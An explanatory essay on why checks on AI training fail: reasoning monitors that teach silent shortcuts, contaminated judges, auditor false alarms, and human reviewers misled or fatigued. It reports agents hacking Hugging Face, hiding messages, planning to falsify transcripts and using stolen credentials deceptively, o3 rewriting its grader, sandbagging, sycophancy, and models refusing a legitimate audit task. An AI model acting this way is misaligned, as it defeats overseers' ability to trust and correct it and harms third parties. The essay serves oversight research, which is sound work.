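A fixed check can fail without anyone changing it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't mean that it took fewer shortcuts. Google cites the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

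A model could escape the penalty either by avoiding a shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model takes no shortcut in 50, takes one and mentions it in 40, and takes one silently in 10. If a penalty makes mentioned shortcuts a quarter as likely relative to the other two outcomes, the ratio becomes 50 to 10 to 10. Silent shortcuts rise from 10% to 14% of attempts, although nothing rewarded silence directly. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see shortcuts fall from 40% to 14%, when the real fall was from 50% to 29%. If shortcuts also improve the task score, silent ones will become even more common.

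The same problem affects public leaderboards. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how developers of search systems build an AI judge into their products, for example to reorder results. Human assessors confirm that this improves the results. But once many systems contain the judge, a leaderboard that uses the same judge begins to measure how closely they imitate the judge. In the post's deliberately absurd example, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of an old keyword-search method, so that method gets a perfect score.

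Panels and judges from other model families are not a permanent fix, because developers can build those into their systems too. The post argues that human judgment is the only thing they can't build in. That is true only of new human judgments, since a policy can learn to exploit a reward model trained on recorded ones. The post allows for this by recommending that the judge be tested against new human verdicts on current systems in every cycle.

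Even a test that never enters training becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true pass rate of 70%, and a developer tries each on 100 held-out cases. Chance alone moves each result by about 4.6 points, so if the results vary independently, the best version will typically score about 79%. The developer would report a nine-point improvement that doesn't exist. A separate set of cases, used once on the chosen version, would usually give a figure of about 70%.

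Developers may want to use a check that detects shortcuts well as a reward. Doing so might reduce shortcuts for a while, but they would then know less about how many remained. To keep some checks out of both training and selection, they have to accept that the model will sometimes fail those checks without being trained on the result.

### Why values are harder to anchor

Whether an answer in mathematics is correct doesn't depend on who labels it. If a mathematician finds an error in a proof, others can look at the faulty line and agree, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. People often can't settle a value judgment this way. One reader may find an answer about a drinking problem condescending and another may find it kind, even after both have looked at the same sentence.

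This changes what the correction formula estimates. With correct labels, it estimates the share of answers that are correct, but with value judgments it estimates the share that this group of raters would approve. Suppose the raters approve flattering answers too readily, so that their approval rate is on average 5 points higher than that of the people who will use the model. With 200 labels, the standard error of about 3 points partly hides this bias. Collecting 20,000 labels makes the estimate very precise but leaves it 5 points too high.

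Models trained on the same outside signal can also pick up its faults. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains an agent together with a critic that advises it, using the same outside reward model for both. The paper notes that if this reward is biased or incomplete, the critic may learn its quirks and pass them to the agent. A withheld answer key would reveal the problem in mathematics, but withheld labels for values often come from similar people with similar instructions, so the test may have the same bias.

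Choosing which cases to label is also harder for moral questions. CARE looks for problems where the vote is probably wrong, but when a model's answers to a moral question are split, one side may be mistaken or thoughtful people may disagree on the question. In the second case, training on a single label would teach the model one rater's opinion as if it were the correct answer.

Many value-laden answers include parts that can be checked against outside evidence or rules. Medical evidence settles whether food removes the bleeding risk of ibuprofen with warfarin, and a statute or company policy can settle whether a contract may run for three years. Wahi suggests testing such rules by asking whether they would still be correct if every case in the test set were replaced. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a governing standard, but not if the program inferred it because three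 failing cases happened to exceed that length. The two rules could have identical wording, so a developer has to know where a rule came from.

Outside checks are weakest for tone, tact and the balance between what a user wants and what is good for them. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a flattering policy will do well on a fresh random sample, on the held-out cases and in the final test. Collecting more labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem.

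## What human reviewers can check, and where they fail

People label answers for a training loop, and they may also write the criteria, settle disputed verdicts, approve changes to the rules and decide when to stop a run. Each job can reveal some kinds of failure but is almost useless for catching others.

| Human role | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | Requirements a model would leave out, such as asking about kidney disease | Tricks that appear only once the policy is training |
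| Labelling a random sample | A judge's common errors and how often they occur | Rare errors, and biases the labellers share |
| Deciding appeals and disagreements | Unclear rules, and rules that defeat their own purpose | Errors on which all judges agree and about which nobody complains |
| Approving changes to rules | Edits that plainly drop or reverse a requirement | Edits that read well but change verdicts |
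| Stopping a run | Visible harm, even if nobody knows the cause | Harm nobody has noticed, and causes that survive a restart |

Sending people only the cases that split the judges directs them to hard cases but misses errors the judges share. Kohli's nine judges were wrong about 9% of the time even when they were unanimous. Appeals can also miss errors, since a user who enjoyed a flattering answer has no reason to complain. An approver who reads only a rule's new wording can miss a harmful edit, as Ding and colleagues' human reviewers often did.

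People can stop a training run before they understand what went wrong. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data. But someone has to notice the problem first, and it may return when the run resumes.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI paused and restarted its tests shortly before its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in a shared store of software packages. The company paused some evaluations, fixed a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to an empty copy of the store. It approved a restart on July 7. By the next day, new agents were leaving each other messages in the store, using only the ordinary permission to install packages.

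This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

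They had already worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years.

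The team therefore had what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents" do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

The analysis agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message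 board had approved the change.

#### What the team could verify

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent could trace only three of those to the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had supplied by then. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and in a new sample of 100 messages the agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The team also compared its reconstructed times with 20 exact times from OpenAI's records.

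A person can confirm who wrote a message by looking at one passage. Confirming what an agent was trying to do is much harder, because the messages made little sense without long stretches of context. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR's team had little time to read the results of several of its 12 searches for particular behaviours. The team saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The report's counts and dates are therefore more trustworthy than its descriptions of the agents' motives.

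METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. People also couldn't rely on the agents to warn them. A search found no agents that tried to, though between three and six briefly considered it.

### How much an AI auditor catches

METR (2025) had already built a test for this kind of auditing, called MALT. It contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found unwanted behaviour in 1,676, including reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). With false alarms limited to 5%, the best AI monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the bad cases.

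In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test in October 2026. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of records, in which agents took risky actions for users. At the same 5% limit, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging in METR's records. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task when given METR's original prompt.

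All the auditors spotted a case in which OpenAI's o3 altered the function that graded its work so that every submission passed. The sandbagging figure is harder to interpret because METR produced most of the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to underperform and then editing mentions of the instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that such examples are often obvious and that good results on them don't show that a monitor would catch real sabotage.

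Hall and Thompson found that catching more real problems also meant raising more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The ratio depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is. If 1% of 100,000 records contain reward hacking, an auditor that catches 98% of it and flags 5% of the clean records raises 980 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. At ten minutes each, a person would need almost 1,000 hours to check all of them. If only 0.1% of the records contain reward hacking, the same auditor raises about 51 false alarms for each correct one.

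*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found the same trade-off in most of the monitors it tested. Training a small monitor on more than 150,000 examples helped mainly with misbehaviour similar to those examples.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors aren't suitable where nearly every case matters, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such estimates require an accurate false-alarm rate. In the example with 1% misbehaviour, the auditor flags 5.93% of all records. A developer who knows the false-alarm rate is 5% can work back to the true 1%. If the developer believes the rate is 5.5%, the same calculation gives less than 0.5%. When misbehaviour is rare, people still have to check enough clean records to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

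### Random checks and targeted checks

A person can also ignore the alarms and check verdicts at random. If a share $p$ of all verdicts is seriously wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If serious errors occur in $p = 1\%$ of verdicts, 300 checks find at least one about 95% of the time. With $p = 0.1\%$, the chance falls to about 26%, and the reviewer needs about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95%. In a loop with a million verdicts, a rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 serious errors, and the policy may learn to produce more of the answers that cause them.

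The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, but people tend to overlook rare ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI verdicts also missed 30% of errors, and 1% of the verdicts were wrong, they would find at least one error in 300 checks about 88% of the time instead of 95%.

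Targeted checks can find rare errors with much less work. Suppose 0.1% of answers contain serious errors, all in questions about drug interactions, which make up 2% of the total. The error rate within that group is 5%, so 60 random checks there have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But the developer has to suspect drug interactions first.

The METR team's results depended heavily on what it searched for. A general search for deception missed agents that had falsified records of their own commands. After follow-up work found some examples, a search aimed at tampering led to at least 96 transcripts with successful falsifications. All the falsifications the team found were small tests and easy to spot.

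A review can also target too narrow a set of transcripts. The Anthropic review that found three hacking incidents used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed some other transcripts with internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A random sample from outside the original group might have exposed the gap earlier if the missed transcripts were common enough.

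A judge that reads one transcript at a time misses harm visible only across several, as Stein, Brown and colleagues note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. On the ExploitGym message board, agents shared files by splitting them into hundreds or thousands of encoded entries. A reviewer who sampled one entry would have seen a meaningless string of characters.

### Why people approve wrong answers

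Reviewers can find the right record and still misjudge it. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval can make such errors more likely. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on a long text and by about 18 for programming problems.

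The models in that study are now old, and reviewers with more time might have done better. But Zhou's 2026 experiment found the same pattern with AI judges.

Tired reviewers are easier to mislead. In 1940s experiments, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when its pointer occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Reviewing transcripts is a different task, but it also mostly involves waiting for something unusual.

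People also disagree with each other, and AI advice can hide this. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial using a conference paper that had originally received ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people rated the paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and they gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have informed them, or it may have replaced several opinions with one, and a trial with one paper and four people can't show which. Either way, a developer shouldn't count those four ratings as independent checks on the AI.

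Deference is especially hard to prevent when the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) ran two studies in which human judges could see the output of such an AI, and found it hard to help them make better decisions. Accepting the AI's verdict is a sensible habit if it is right nine times out of ten, but a reviewer who always does so catches none of its mistakes.

### When approval itself is the wrong target

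People can also accurately report how they experienced an answer and still push training in the wrong direction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

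OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the favourable results.

Users knew what they liked, but a person who feels encouraged to quit a job or stop a medicine may press thumbs-up at once and discover the harm months later. The testers came closer to finding the problem, but they hadn't quantified their impression, and it did not block the release. The last safeguard was withdrawing the update, which happened quickly because the flattery was obvious to the public. A subtler bias could have stayed in place much longer.

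### AI that points out flaws

In AI-assisted review, a model looks for evidence or faults and a person makes the decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases that a claimant can win because the other side hasn't responded. Reviewers checked whether each case met a list of requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the documents, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they needed about 26% less time per requirement.

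This kind of task suits AI assistance because the reviewer can check the cited document. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a harder case, in which the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping. The task was to judge whether sentences Gemini wrote were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

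The AI checked each sentence many times, and the share of its verdicts that agreed measured its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Having people judge just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied what people saw while judging these sentences. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided people when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. When people saw only the AI's search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Combining several such ratings per sentence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

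The AI made roughly 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences it was confident about, which reviewers never saw. Even perfect reviewers therefore could not have raised the total accuracy above about 93.5%. A system that sends people only the doubtful cases still needs random checks of the confident ones.

The benefit of the AI's help also faded. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help rose to 82.7%. The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help to the reviewers' skill.

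Anthropic reports a more direct test of oversight, in which a person worked with an AI auditing agent to examine five models. They identified all three that were openly trying to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But five models is a small sample, and a model that hid its aim would be harder to find.

#### Letting two models argue

Another proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each system will expose the other's false claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates covered topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, in three turns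 of at most 100 words.

The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before they read a debate on the question to 57.6% afterwards. In the comparison condition, a single AI argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped, but the result was only moderately better than chance. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. The debate group started well below chance, which left more room to improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in a group added nothing.

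AI judges benefited much less consistently. When no belief was planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most other models showed no significant change. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps human reviewers will also help a cheaper AI that replaces them.

Earlier trials also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but short debates without full access to the information did not help. In Jain and colleagues' study, a one-turn debate neither helped people when the AI was right nor misled them when it was wrong. Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI feedback, but another study found that debaters learned to exploit the judge.

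### Whose judgment counts

The questions in all these trials had correct answers. When reviewers judge values, the result depends on which people the developer asks, and developers often leave much of that choice to contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The article is about security, but it also shows how many people whom the developer did not select can influence a model.

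In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

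The method looked for agreement, so it left out some of the questions on which people most needed a decision. It excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The participants also all lived in one country, and they chose only the text. Different models can interpret the same principle differently, so choosing the wording doesn't give the public control over the verdicts unless members of the public also review a sample of them.

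Even a representative panel may not stay independent of the AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from text those users write. Views become more uniform, and a false belief can become fixed because users and models each treat the other's agreement as new evidence. The researchers found sustained drops in the diversity of ideas in real conversations after new versions of GPT came out. These drops fit the hypothesis but don't prove that the models changed anyone's mind, because other things changed at the same time, including who used the models and for what.

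Even a small effect would matter if it kept recurring. Suppose 55% of people hold a view, a popular model always supports it, and each round persuades a tenth of those who still disagree. After ten rounds, 84% hold the view, though nobody has offered new evidence. A developer who compared the model with fresh human labels would see agreement rise and might conclude that the model had improved.

This weakens the University of New Hampshire post's argument that human judgment stays outside the loop. A developer can partly protect the independence of that judgment by collecting reviewers' verdicts before they see the AI's, and by including people who rarely use such systems. If frequent users move towards the model's view and the others don't, the model may be influencing them, but they may also have learned something true from it. On a question of values, there is no answer key to show which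 has happened.
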